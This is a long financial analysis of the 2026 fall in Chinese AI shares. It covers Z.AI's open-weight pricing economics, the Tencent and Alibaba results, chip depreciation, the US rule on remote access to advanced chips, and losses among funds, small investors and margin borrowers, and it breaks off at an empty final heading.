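An American developer that keeps the weights of its best models (the numbers learned in training) private can charge a price that includes a share of the models' development cost. A Chinese developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control over price, because any company with enough suitable chips can then sell access to the model, if the licence allows. The developer can still charge for running the model, but it has to compete with those companies.

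The example below is based on Z.AI's results, except for the price of 10 yuan per million tokens, which is a round number and not its actual price. In the first half, Z.AI spent about 75% of its API revenue on serving API customers. Its research cost 355 million yuan a month, equal to about 39% of August's revenue. In the example, a rival host pays the same to run the model, charges 10% more than that and has no research to fund.

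| Yuan per million tokens | Z.AI at its own price | Rival host | Z.AI matching the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 10.00 | 8.25 | 8.25 |
| Cost of running the model | 7.50 | 7.50 | 7.50 |
| Left over | 2.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Research | 3.90 | 0 | 3.90 |
| Profit or loss | −1.40 | +0.75 | −3.15 |

The rival makes a profit at a price that would more than double Z.AI's loss if Z.AI matched it. If Z.AI doesn't match it, customers can switch to the rival and keep using the same model. A 25% price cut would be enough to eliminate Z.AI's gross profit on the API.

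Z.AI is better placed than the example suggests in one respect, since a developer usually knows best how to run its own model cheaply. Z.AI says its computing cost per token fell about 80% during the first half. But it lacks large data centres of its own, as 龚进辉 points out. Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance have them and can undercut it. A company that gives away its model and charges for processing power is in a weak position if it has to rent that power.

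### Were prices actually falling?

The Financial Times, quoted by Schwartz, argued that open-weight models had led to "intense price competition" in both China and America. But Z.AI's average API price rose about 101% between the start of the year and the end of August, while customers used more than 40 times as many tokens, according to 李 (2026), in *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%*. 孙 reported that the company's overseas subscriptions cost nearly as much as Anthropic's Claude Code, even though anyone could download GLM-5.2, Z.AI's leading model in June.

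Releasing a model's weights for free does not necessarily drive down the price its developer can charge. Many customers will pay extra for a service that works well and gets the newest model first, and few companies have enough spare chips to host a very large model. If running costs fell and prices rose, as Z.AI says, then by August the API's gross margin was probably well above the half-year average of 25%.

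Z.AI also showed signs of pressure. It priced a newer model, GLM-5.3-Flash, at about a tenth of the price of GLM-5.2. That may only reflect a lower running cost, since only 18 billion of the model's 320 billion parameters are active for each token. But customers who find the cheaper model good enough will spend much less. Z.AI's ten biggest customers had also increased their daily use 98-fold, more than twice the growth across the whole platform. Large customers have the most to gain from finding a cheaper host or running the weights themselves.

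The Financial Times' argument is best read as an account of what investors feared. Z.AI's revenue through August shows no damage from price competition. Yet its shares fell 72% between 31 August and 24 November, with the half-year accounts still the latest available. The newspaper also called the slide in Chinese technology shares a "repricing" of crowded AI bets, which could happen without a fall in token prices.

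### Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8

A strong open-weight model from DeepSeek helped start the boom in Chinese AI shares in January 2025. Two more appeared in July 2026, and shares fell. Moonshot, an unlisted Beijing developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and 孙 ranked it behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in general ability. It came first in Code Arena, a public ranking of models' programming. Alibaba presented Qwen 3.8 the same month. *How China is bursting the AI bubble* (Buchmann, 2026) reported that both companies claimed to have almost caught up with their American rivals. Both charged a fraction of the Americans' prices.

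Z.AI's shares fell 28% on 17 July, the day after Moonshot released K3, and another 20% on the next trading day. Hu Yanping, a professor at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, told 每经网 that China's leading developers were now taking turns holding the technical lead and that none could expect to keep it for long. Z.AI's high share price had rested partly on the hope that it could. Moonshot was not publicly traded, so investors impressed by K3 could act on that view only by selling shares in its competitors.

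Other factors besides K3 contributed to the fall. The main indexes in Hong Kong and on the mainland reached new lows for that stage of the decline on 17 July, and Z.AI had just added nearly 20 million shares to the market. Two days before that sale finished, the company's founder, Tang Jie, told staff in a letter that it would not focus on making money in the short term. That approach was sensible for a research laboratory, but investors had begun to ask about profits. Still, a 28% drop is too large to attribute to the general market decline, and a competitor's release is a more plausible trigger than a lock-up that had ended ten days earlier.

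Buchmann expected the cheap models to hurt American developers most. He argued that a model with 90% of the performance at 20% of the cost is the better choice for many uses. He also said that Chinese companies keep development cheap partly through distillation, training a model on a stronger one's answers. American officials have accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. Buchmann's argument about customers is reasonable, but stock prices over the following months did not fit it. The Nasdaq reached a record in early October, while Z.AI was losing most of its remaining value. One reason may be that cheap Chinese models compete most directly with each other, for customers who have already shown that they care about price.

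### The fall of 25 November

Z.AI's shares fell more than 15% on 25 November, while the Hang Seng Tech Index lost only 2.6%. Neither 东方财富网's *香港恒生科技指数收跌2.56%，华虹宏力跌超17%，宁德时代跌超12%* (2026) nor Sina's market report gave a cause specific to the company. The most likely cause is a sell-off in AI shares that had begun in New York the day before.

Anthropic's shares closed at $81.91 on 24 November, their fourth day of trading, below their offering price of $83. Sina mentioned this directly after Z.AI's fall. Chinese investors have reason to compare the two companies, because the press calls Z.AI "China's Anthropic", and a lower price for Anthropic makes Z.AI look expensive. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI computing, fell almost 12% the same day. The yield on one of its bonds rose above 17%, a sign that lenders doubted they would be repaid.

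Other AI shares in Hong Kong fell just as hard. MiniMax lost over 13%, the chipmaker Hua Hong over 17%, and the chip designers Iluvatar CoreX and Biren over 18% and over 24% respectively. The chip companies fell further than Z.AI, so bad news about Z.AI alone probably didn't cause the declines. The main Hong Kong indexes rose early in the day before falling back, so investors were not simply reacting to the American closing prices. But by then Z.AI's shares could move sharply on little news. The previous morning they had been up 15% and down 3% within two hours.

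The hedge fund Banxia predicted in May that disappointment over Anthropic would burst the bubble. By the time Anthropic's shares disappointed, Z.AI had already lost almost 90% of its peak value, so Anthropic's performance can explain only the last part of Z.AI's fall. Z.AI lost nearly 6% more on 2 December, after the market's rebound, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong Shares End Lower as Tech Stocks Underperform Wednesday* (2026).

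### DeepSeek and Moonshot

Developers without listed shares have no daily share price, so the loss totals exclude them. Their valuations become visible only when they raise money or go public. 孙 reported that in July DeepSeek was talking to new investors about a funding round that would value it at about $71 billion, excluding the new investment. Z.AI was worth about $66 billion on the day of that report.

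Valuations under discussion can still change before investors pay them. DeepSeek would have been worth about $21 billion by 24 November if investors had marked it down as steeply as Z.AI. The comparison is crude because a small pool of nervous traders sets Z.AI's price every day, while DeepSeek is not publicly traded. But an investor negotiating with DeepSeek or Moonshot in late November could point to a listed competitor valued at about $20 billion, with $1.6 billion of annualised revenue.

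## Tencent, Alibaba and other internet groups

Shares in China's big internet companies had already fallen sharply when chip shares peaked. Tencent runs the messaging app WeChat and publishes games, and Alibaba owns the shopping sites Taobao and Tmall. By the end of June, each company's shares had fallen more than 29% in 2026, and together the two had lost $337 billion of market value, The Business Times reported. Alibaba's Hong Kong shares were down about 43% for the year when it published its third-quarter results on 19 November, according to 凤凰网. About two thirds of that loss therefore came before July.

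Investors had never valued Alibaba as highly relative to its profit as they valued chip companies. At about HK$81 a share on 19 November, it was worth roughly 1.4 trillion yuan, or 17 times its annualised adjusted profit for the past six months. At the end-of-2025 share price, the same profit would give a multiple of about 30. That is close to the Nasdaq 100's multiple and far below the STAR 50's 250, so a burst valuation bubble is a weak explanation for Alibaba's fall.

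### Why they missed the spring rally

In the spring, investors were buying shares in companies that sell AI hardware. Tencent and Alibaba buy that hardware. When a memory shortage raises prices, CXMT's profit rises and so do Alibaba's costs. Alibaba's capital spending (money spent on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and AI chips) grew 60% in the third quarter, which the company attributed to more expensive chip components, faster expansion, extra processors for AI agents and the timing of purchases, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026).

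AI was also a fairly small part of these businesses. From April to June, the months of the rally, Alibaba's cloud and computing division brought in 48.4 billion yuan, or 18% of the company's revenue. Investors could bet almost entirely on AI by buying Z.AI or Cambricon, while an Alibaba share was mostly a stake in Chinese shopping.

Shopping was weak. Alibaba's results announcement for the quarter ending June 2026, *2026年六月底止季度业绩公告* (2026), showed operating profit 57% lower than a year before. Income from merchants' fees and advertising fell 7%, entirely because Alibaba changed how it records merchant subsidies. Without that change, this income would have grown only 1%, because transactions had slowed. Free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was an outflow of 44.7 billion yuan, up from 18.8 billion. Investors did not see these accounts until August, but they already knew that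 consumers were spending little and that AI was expensive.

The MSCI China index, in which both companies weigh heavily, lost 15% in the first half. Only Indonesia's market did worse.

### Third-quarter results

| July–September 2026 (billion yuan) | Tencent | Change from a year before | Alibaba | Change from a year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 207.3 | +8% | 271.5 | +10% |
| Operating profit | 59.1 | −7% | 29.1 | +443% |
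| Adjusted operating profit | 68.1 | −6% | 32.6 | +260% |
| Capital spending | 81.4 | +527% | 50.5 | +60% |
| Free cash flow | −69.1 | From +58.5 | −34.5 | Larger outflow |
| Cloud revenue | – | +35% | 61.0 | +53% |

Tencent's revenue and profit figures come from its results announcement of 18 November, and its spending and cash flow figures come from 郑 (2026), *资本开支814亿、同比增527%*. The Alibaba figures come from 饶 (2026), *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. The adjusted figures leave out items such as share-based pay and write-downs.

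Alibaba's net profit tripled to 64.4 billion yuan, but this is a poor measure of its business because the company booked 73.3 billion yuan of interest and investment gains. Adjusted net profit was 19.9 billion yuan, well short of the roughly 26 billion analysts expected. UBS thought a one-off tax item probably explained the gap and noted that adjusted operating profit had beaten forecasts by 16%, according to 中金在线's *瑞银：阿里巴巴-W(09988)云业务增长强劲 经调整EBITA胜预期* (2026).

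### Tencent's AI bill

Tencent's older businesses mostly did well. Revenue rose 11% from games in China and 19% from advertising, but fell 9% from games abroad. Gross profit grew by 7.1 billion yuan, but administrative costs, which include research, grew by 9.8 billion, so operating profit fell. 郑 reports that those costs would have risen only 2% without research, so AI spending accounts for nearly all of the increase.

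Tencent also reported that its adjusted operating profit would have been 83.3 billion yuan without its AI products, up 8%. The actual figure was 68.1 billion, so the AI products reduced profit by about 15 billion yuan in three months, compared with less than 5 billion a year earlier. Tencent decides which costs to assign to AI products and has a reason to assign too many, but the size of the increase in research spending makes the estimate believable.

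Tencent's cash flow looks much worse than its profit, mainly because it paid for a lot of computing in advance. Free cash flow would have been +16.9 billion yuan without these prepayments, so they must have come to about 86 billion. Tencent counts them under operations rather than capital spending, so they are probably for rented computing. Together with the 65.1 billion it paid for equipment and buildings, they equal almost 75% of the quarter's revenue.

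Without the prepayments, Tencent's operations would have brought in about 89 billion yuan in cash. Jiemian's *Tencent's profit jumps nearly 20% in Q3* gives 85.3 billion for the same quarter of 2025, so the existing business was still producing as much cash as before. Tencent went from 58.2 billion of net cash at the end of June to 13.7 billion of net debt three months later. That debt is less than one month's profit, and Tencent is in no financial trouble. But its shareholders have lost the spare cash that might have paid for dividends or share buybacks.

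The 527% rise in Tencent's capital spending is measured from a low base of about 13 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2025. Quartr's *Tencent (700) Q3 2025 earnings summary* records that the company was then spending less than planned because it could not get enough AI chips. The 179% increase over the first nine months of 2026 is a fairer measure and still very large.

### Did Tencent lose first place?

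Faisal, drawing on Bloomberg, wrote that the poor results cost Tencent its position as China's most valuable listed company, which passed to the state banks ICBC and Agricultural Bank of China. Since only one company can hold that position, Faisal may mean that both banks overtook Tencent, or the order of the two banks may depend on how market value is calculated. Each bank has A-shares and H-shares at different prices, and some rankings apply the A-share price to every share while others value the two classes separately.

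Tencent may have lost first place by market value much earlier, to the chipmaker CXMT. Tencent and Alibaba together lost $337 billion, more than 29% of their combined value, which left them worth at most $825 billion at the end of June. Alibaba accounted for roughly $245 billion of that, so Tencent was worth no more than about $580 billion, or 3.9 trillion yuan. CXMT reached 4 trillion yuan on 27 August, so it was worth more than Tencent that day unless Tencent's shares had recovered over the summer. By early November CXMT had fallen to about 2.6 trillion yuan, and a bank could then have overtaken both CXMT and Tencent.

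Tencent therefore probably lost the top position, but Faisal's account is weak evidence of when and to whom. The explanation is also doubtful, because most companies do not lose such a lead over a 7% fall in one quarter's profit, and Tencent's shares had already dropped by far more than 7% before the quarter began.

### Alibaba: delivery and AI

Alibaba's profit rose while Tencent's fell, but the rise had little to do with AI. In 2025 Alibaba spent heavily on subsidies for instant retail, the delivery of meals and groceries within about an hour, where it competes with Meituan. It has since cut its losses in that business. The table divides the change in adjusted operating profit among Alibaba's businesses. Several of the 2025 figures are calculated from growth rates, and "everything else" is the remainder.

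| Billion yuan | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-commerce, including instant retail | 11.3 | 38.9 | +27.5 |
| Cloud and computing | 4.0 | 8.8 | +4.8 |
| AI models and apps | −3.4 | −10.5 | −7.1 |
| Everything else | −2.8 | −4.6 | −1.7 |
| Total | 9.1 | 32.6 | +23.6 |

The e-commerce improvement was almost four times as large as the extra loss on AI models and apps. 信報財經新聞's *9988業績丨阿里巴巴第二季經調整盈利增92%* attributes the improvement mainly to instant retail, and partly to wholesale and smaller losses abroad. Alibaba does not publish its instant-retail loss. Jiang Fan, its e-commerce head, expects to halve it in 2027 and make a profit in the financial year ending March 2029, so the subsidies will continue for some time.

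Alibaba's retail business also had problems unrelated to AI. Revenue from merchant fees and advertising fell again, by 5%, although under the old accounting method it grew 1%. Sales by the international shopping sites fell 8%, which Alibaba blamed on new European customs rules.

Alibaba makes money renting out computing but loses money running its own AI apps. The cloud division's adjusted profit was 14.5% of its revenue. The Qwen app and the model laboratory lost more than twice their revenue, partly because answering each user's question takes computing time. Together with the cloud division, they went from a small profit to a loss of about 1.7 billion yuan.

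AI accounts for most of the cash outflow. Alibaba's operations brought in 15.7 billion yuan, and it spent 50.5 billion yuan on long-lived assets. 第一财经 reported that smaller delivery losses and advance payments from cloud customers limited the outflow. The advance payments are a good sign, since customers who pay early are presumably worried about getting enough computing capacity.

### Has Alibaba's spending peaked?

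Faisal also reported that Alibaba had signalled a possible peak in its capital spending. Spending fell by a quarter from the 67.8 billion yuan spent in April to June. On the results call, chief executive Eddie Wu said that Alibaba might lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032 and reduce capital spending somewhat, according to 钛媒体's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*.

But on the same call Wu said Alibaba's investment would be largest in 2027 and the first half of 2028, which is hard to reconcile with a peak in 2026. One quarter's drop is also weak evidence of a peak, because the company says its purchases are uneven. Alibaba will probably build less by 2032 than it had planned but spend more next year than this year.

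Alibaba can afford to keep spending. It held 474.5 billion yuan of cash and liquid investments at the end of June, before subtracting debt, and raised another HK$80 billion in August by selling new shares to pay for AI. Its free cash outflow over the past two quarters was 79 billion yuan. At that pace, the June reserves alone would last three years, and Wu expects cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028.

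### How a chip's cost reaches profit

A company that buys AI chips pays for them at once, but its accounts spread the cost over the chips' expected working life as yearly depreciation. A purchase of 60 billion yuan lowers free cash flow by 60 billion in the first year. It lowers yearly profit by 20 billion if the company expects the chips to last three years, and by 10 billion if it expects them to last six.

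That range comes from the fund manager Zeyuan, which estimates that AI chips last three to six years under heavy use. In Hedgeweek's *Chinese hedge funds suffer double-digit losses in October AI selloff*, Zeyuan warns that data-centre spending may therefore be a recurring cost rather than a one-off one. The next table shows a company that spends 60 billion yuan on chips every year.

| Billion yuan | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
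|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash spent | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Cost in profit, three-year life | 20 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Cost in profit, six-year life | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |

The yearly cost ends up at 60 billion in both cases, but by the sixth year the company has six years' worth of chips running if they last, and only three years' worth if they don't. A company that assumes its chips will last six years and finds them useless after three also has to write off the half of their cost it has not yet counted.

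Wu has said that Alibaba expects to recover the cost of AI computing within three years. A chip that takes the full three years to pay for itself makes a profit only if it keeps running after that. If it runs for another three years, most of its revenue in that period is profit, though prices will probably be lower because customers pay less to use older chips.

Most of the cost of this year's purchases has not yet been deducted from profit. The table below gives a rough upper limit on the remaining effect by treating all recent capital spending as chips. The actual effect should be smaller because some of the spending went on land and buildings, which last much longer, and current profits already include a little of the depreciation.

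| Billion yuan | Tencent | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | 166.2 (January–September) | 118.2 (April–September) |
| Yearly cost over three years | 55.4 | 39.4 |
| Yearly cost over six years | 27.7 | 19.7 |
| Adjusted operating profit at a yearly rate | 292 | 120 |
| Cost as a share of that profit | 9–19% | 16–33% |

Tencent can absorb this fairly easily. How long its chips last matters a good deal to Alibaba, because a third of its operating profit would be at risk if they lasted only three years and brought in no new revenue. The assumption of no new revenue is much too pessimistic, though, because Alibaba's cloud revenue is growing fast.

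### The November export rule

Chinese companies cannot freely buy the best American AI chips, but until November they could rent them in data centres abroad. A new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, restricts this. The bureau announced it on 15 November, and it took effect on 19 November. News reports have concentrated on five countries. The official text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), contains two separate requirements that matter for the internet groups.

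One rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the transaction.

The second requirement, which is the more serious one for Chinese renters, applies to data centres anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to a company whose headquarters, or whose parent's headquarters, are in China or another country under an American arms embargo. An American cloud company can still fill a data centre in Malaysia with Nvidia chips, but it needs a licence if it plans to rent a large amount of that capacity to Tencent. The same would be true if the data centre were in Japan.

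According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, the threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rates about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Operators have to combine the totals for data centres that they run as a single linked system. Hundreds of chips are enough for many business uses, but companies train leading models on many thousands.

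The rule is not a complete ban, because the bureau will consider licence applications case by case. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for shoppers or posts for social media users. This exemption protects much of what Tencent and Alibaba do with AI in advertising and shopping, but not model training or renting computing to others.

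### What the rule costs Tencent and Alibaba

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, called the restrictions "unfortunate" and said the company's next model would now take longer to train (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). At Alibaba, Wu now expects cloud revenue to grow by 30–45% in 2027, compared with 53% in the latest quarter.

At the third-quarter pace, the cloud division's revenue is about 244 billion yuan a year. Growth of 53% would add 129 billion yuan, while growth of 30–45% would add 73–110 billion, which is 20–56 billion less. At the division's current margin, that would reduce profit by 3–8 billion yuan, or at most 7% of Alibaba's adjusted operating profit. This probably overstates the rule's first-year cost, because growth might have slowed anyway as the business got bigger.

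The later years are harder to judge. Alibaba still aims for more than $100 billion in cloud revenue from outside customers by 2030, with a 20% profit margin. The cloud division's revenue is now about $36 billion a year, even counting sales to other parts of the group, and would need to grow by roughly 29% a year to reach that goal. Growth at the bottom of Wu's range would barely be enough.

A chip shortage can temporarily make a company's finances look better. Tencent had healthy free cash flow in 2025 partly because it could not buy all the chips it wanted. If the rule forces it to spend less in 2027, its cash flow will improve again, but its AI revenue will be weaker later.

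Both companies are turning to Chinese chips. Alibaba expects most of its new AI computing after 2027 to come from its own chip unit, T-Head, and will invest heavily in production, 财新网 reported. T-Head plans to launch its next chip, the V900, in early 2027. But the advanced production lines it needs in China are already short of capacity. The American rule also leaves factories abroad fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from a Chinese designer is not restricted, so T-Head can expect little help from them.

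Julia Pan of the broker UOB Kay Hian told Bloomberg that technology shares would "stay stuck" as long as China's access to chips remained limited, Faisal reported. She may be right about 2027, but the rule cannot explain the 29% that Tencent and Alibaba had lost by June, five months before it was published. Alibaba's shares also rose more than 2% on the morning after Wu lowered the cloud forecast, while the Hang Seng Tech Index was down almost 4%.

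### Kuaishou, NetEase, Meituan and Baidu

The smaller internet groups have less to spend on AI and fewer other businesses to fund it. Faisal reports that the game company NetEase and the video app Kuaishou both disappointed investors with their latest results. Kuaishou, which sells an AI video generator called Kling, stopped publishing forecasts and AI revenue figures. Companies seldom withhold good figures, so its AI revenue may be weak, though Kuaishou may have had other reasons.

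Companies in the Hang Seng Tech Index together missed analysts' revenue forecasts by 1.1%, the biggest miss in two years, and analysts have cut their profit forecasts by 2.5% since October. Tencent's adjusted share of the profits of companies in which it holds large stakes also fell, from 10.3 billion yuan to 8.8 billion, mainly because some of the Chinese internet companies among them earned less.

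Meituan's main problem is food delivery. It depends on delivery far more than Alibaba does and has no cloud business of comparable size to offset the cost of a price war. Alibaba's plan to halve its losses should make that war less expensive for both companies, but Meituan's shares still fell 4.3% on 25 November, more than the index.

Baidu, the search company, is closer to Alibaba in this respect. It has a cloud business, large data centres and its own AI chips. Because Baidu is headquartered in China, the new American rule covers any large amount of computing it rents abroad.

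## Funds and individual investors

Founders and early backers bore much of the paper loss because they own most of the shares in the newer companies. Unitree lost about 255 billion yuan of market value between its first trade in August and mid-September, but the holders of its few tradable shares bore only about 19 billion yuan of that loss. The founder and early investors had paid very little for their stakes. Most of the people who lost money they had invested had bought shares on the market, directly or through funds.

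### Mutual funds

Several of China's best-known fund managers switched to AI shares just before the peak. They had made their names as value investors, who look for solid companies at low prices, and had held consumer shares for years. In the second quarter they sold many of these and bought shares in chipmakers and optical-parts makers. Their funds all lost value in July, according to *Chinese fund managers’ pursuit of AI plays backfires* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com.

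Liu Yanchun's fund at Great Wall Invesco lost 28% that month, slightly more than the STAR 50. It had bought Innolight and Konfoong Materials International, which supplies chip factories, and cut its consumer and pharmaceutical holdings. Liu must have moved most of the portfolio, because consumer shares were recovering at the time and a fund with half its money still in them could hardly have lost so much.

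The article also lists Zhang Kun of E Fund among those hurt, but his inclusion is harder to justify. Zhang's main fund, once the largest equity mutual fund on the mainland, lost 1.2% in July, while the CSI 300 fell 7.9%. Zhang had also bought AI shares, but evidently not many.

Other mutual funds had bought before the spring surge. Sinolink reported that funds held an average of 31.5% in AI hardware in March. A fund that kept that share until June would have lost about 15% of its value by 26 November from those holdings alone, if they fell in line with the STAR 50.

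### Hedge funds in October

Chinese hedge funds, known in China as private securities funds, take money from wealthy people and institutions. ChiNext fell 23% in October, and an index of Chinese private stock funds fell 11.35%, according to 财新网's *全球六成对冲基金10月亏损 中国私募股票策略跌超一成* (2026). Some funds lost far more, while a few Asian funds outside the mainland made small gains.

| Fund | October 2026 | January–October 2026 |
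|---|---|---|
| Wenbo (one stock-picking fund) | −22.7% | −34.2% |
| Oriental Harbor (one fund) | −21.7% | −11.8% |
| High-Flyer (one CSI 500 fund) | −19.6% | −18.6% |
| Aspex | −16% | – |
| Valliance Long-Short | −6.7% | – |
| CloudAlpha Singularity | Nearly −3% | – |
| Modular Asian Macro | +0.3% | +5.8% |
| Alpine flagship fund | +0.6% | +30.6% |

The first three results come from 每经网, which picked out heavy losers, so they are worse than the typical fund's. The next three come from Hedgeweek's *Asia hedge funds hit by AI selloff*, and the two gains come from 金融界's *亚洲对冲基金10月遭遇亏损 但仍守住年内涨幅* (2026). Even so, 东方财富网's *10月回撤不改韧性* (2026) reported that only five of the 55 big Chinese firms that had published October results made money.

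Part of this loss came from American shares. Oriental Harbor's founder, Dan Bin, is well known for believing in American technology companies. At the end of September, the firm's overseas fund had 27% of its money in Google and 19% in Nvidia, with Intel its third-largest holding. Intel fell 45% in October. These three holdings alone would have cost the fund about 13% of its value.

The most extreme case was a small fund at Jiayue Investment, which lost 32.31% in the week of 12–16 October. *单周最大回撤超30%，部分私募产品年内收益告负* (梁, 2026) puts the value of a unit in the fund at about 0.50 yuan at the end of March, more than 2 yuan at the end of June and 0.69 yuan in mid-October. A client who joined in March was still up by more than a third, while one who joined at the end of June had lost about two thirds.

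Quantitative funds, which use computer models to choose shares, did worse on average than funds run by human stock pickers. High-Flyer, whose founder also set up DeepSeek, is one of them. Many of these funds promise to beat an index by a small margin, so they stay almost fully invested whatever the market does. They hold hundreds of shares, but their models favoured similar kinds, such as small companies and recent winners, which fell together. Funds tied to the CSI 1000, an index of smaller companies, lost 16.7% in October, according to Hedgeweek's *China quant hedge funds suffer double-digit losses in October tech rout*. All six index-linked strategies it covers also did worse than their indexes.

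October's figures leave out the July losses. In the third quarter, larger stock-picking funds lost 5.2% on average and larger quantitative funds lost 9.7%, according to 金融界's *私募透视镜｜冰火两重天！Q3 私募策略分化* (2026). China Securities Journal gives October losses of 10.7% and 13.9% for the two groups. Combining the two periods, a typical stock picker lost about 15% from the end of June to the end of October, and a typical quantitative fund lost about 22%. The samples differ a little, so these figures are rough, but both losses are much smaller than the STAR 50's 40% loss.

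International hedge funds had made larger gains before the selloff and kept more of them. Asia-focused stock pickers were up over 40% for the year in late June, according to Goldman Sachs figures in AsiaOne's *Global hedge funds hammered by AI selloff this week* (2026). By the end of October they were still up 14% for the year, but clients who had joined at the peak had lost almost a fifth of their money.

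The average Chinese fund had not made such gains. 吴 (2026) reported in *万只私募产品前三季度业绩竞赛，CTA领跑，主观多头过半未收红* that stock-picking funds gained 1.56% on average in the first nine months of 2026, and that 55% of them made no money. The best 5% gained 49% or more. Only a small number of managers had profited from the boom, and October's losses hit many who had not.

### Hunjin, Intewise and Visione

Three Chinese hedge funds responded to the fall in very different ways, according to investor letters that Hedgeweek described.

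Hunjin Capital began selling AI hardware shares in May and June and had almost none left by the end of September. It expects AI hardware companies' profitability to peak around 2027, and its position in the sector was neutral or a small bet on further falls. It invested in overseas oil and gas and in Chinese companies whose shares it thought had fallen too far. Hunjin missed the STAR 50's 26% gain in June on any shares it sold in May, but it also avoided the later losses.

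Intewise Capital Management held about 74% of its fund in cash because its manager, Liu Xiaolong, was unsure where the market was going. Shanghai Visione Asset Management stayed largely invested and bought more as prices fell.

By early December, buying in late October had worked out about as well as holding cash. The STAR 50 was at about 1,325 in late October, 40% below its high. Someone who bought it then would have been down 12% on 26 November and up 3% on 4 December. Visione's actual shares may have done better or worse than the index.

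Most large funds were positioned more like Visione than Intewise. China Securities Journal reported that large private stock funds had an average of 83% of their money in shares on 30 October and had been buying more for two weeks. Most of their money was therefore still in the market when it fell in November.

### Clients leave the private funds

李 (2026) reported in *私募总规模15个月连增终结，证券私募单月缩水约8700亿元* that private securities funds shrank from 9.13 trillion yuan to 8.26 trillion in October, a drop of 9.5%. Falling share prices could account for most of the drop, since stock funds lost about 11%, but clients also withdrew money. Managers registered only 15 billion yuan of new funds, the least in any month of 2026.

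Some of this money had arrived at a bad time. 第一财经 reported in August that private securities funds had grown by more than 1 trillion yuan in one month, apparently July. Share prices were falling steeply then, so clients were probably buying the dip. In October, newer clients were more likely to leave, while long-standing ones more often added money.

Withdrawals can deepen a fall because a fund has to sell shares to pay clients who leave. Private funds in China also traditionally close if a unit that started at 1 yuan falls to 0.70. The Wenbo fund in the table fell below that level in October. A manager whose fund is close to 0.70 has a strong reason to sell before it gets there, even if the shares look cheap.

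### Index funds and foreign investors

An index fund has to hold the shares in its index however expensive they get, so its investors lose almost exactly as much as the index does. Before fees, 10,000 yuan invested in a STAR 50 fund at the end of June was worth about 5,300 yuan on 26 November and 6,160 yuan on 4 December.

The American firm KraneShares runs a STAR 50 fund that trades in the United States, where investors can sell it while Shanghai is closed. The fund fell more than 4% just before the weekend of 21–22 November, Al Bayan reported. The STAR 50 had already lost more than 3% in Shanghai on Friday 20 November, so much of the fund's drop probably reflected that earlier fall. American investors in the fund also gain or lose from changes in the yuan's exchange rate.

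Foreign investors sold Chinese shares but were not the main sellers. *China's Equity Market Plunges 40% As Chipmakers Lose Half Their Value* estimates that they withdrew a net 90 billion yuan through the Hong Kong link from July to September. Mainland investors who had borrowed to buy shares reduced their loans by more than 400 billion yuan in July alone.

Funds that invest across Asia had also been selling for three months by late October. They still held a larger share of their money in China than their benchmarks did, according to HSBC research cited by The Straits Times. They were therefore also exposed to the November lows.

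### Small investors

Reuters described the market as one "dominated by small investors". Chen Wensheng, the small-business owner from Hainan whom Reuters interviewed, had been reassured that state-backed funds owned part of Unitree. By late October, he and his friends were sitting on losses.

Many small investors had gained little beforehand. At one large brokerage branch, only 20% of clients had made more than 1% in 2026 by mid-July, and fewer than 10% had made more than 10%, according to a survey of brokers carried by 凤凰网. The STAR 50 was still up about 22% for the year at the end of that month. One branch is a small sample, but among hedge funds, too, a minority made most of the gains.

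The branch's clients nevertheless put in more money than they took out on 17 July, when ChiNext fell 7%. The index has lost roughly another 30% since then. Professional investors made the same mistake that month.

### Margin debt

Margin debt is money that investors borrow from their brokers to buy shares, secured by the shares themselves. It peaked on 25 June, five days before the STAR 50 index did.

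| Date (2026) | Margin balance (trillion yuan) | Change from peak |
|---|---|---|
| Start of year | 2.56 | – |
| 25 June | 3.03 | – |
| 16 July | 2.86 | −6% |
| 27 October | 2.41 | −20% |
| 20 November | 2.18 | −28% |
| 25 November | About 2.15 | −29% |
| 1 December | 2.22 | −27% |

The balance includes a small amount of shares lent to short sellers, worth about 30 billion yuan on 1 December. Most of the figures up to October come from Yicai Global's *China’s Margin Trading, Securities Lending Balance Drops Over USD93 Billion*, and the 1 December figure comes from 金融界's *融资余额21870.30亿元，较上一交易日增加155.13亿元* (2026). The 25 November level is an estimate based on the loan total in 第一财经's *两市融资余额减少207.42亿元* (2026).

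A loan secured by shares shrinks only when the borrower repays it, usually by selling shares, not when the shares lose value. Borrowers therefore repaid about 880 billion yuan more than they newly borrowed between 25 June and 25 November.

Much of the selling was in AI hardware. In the first half of the year, investors increased their loans for buying electronics shares, which include the chipmakers, by 270 billion yuan. From July to 27 October they reduced those loans by 212 billion. In communications shares, which include makers of optical parts, they added 71 billion and then repaid 76 billion. The borrowing pushed these shares up in the spring, and selling to repay the loans pushed them down in the autumn.

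### How forced selling deepens a fall

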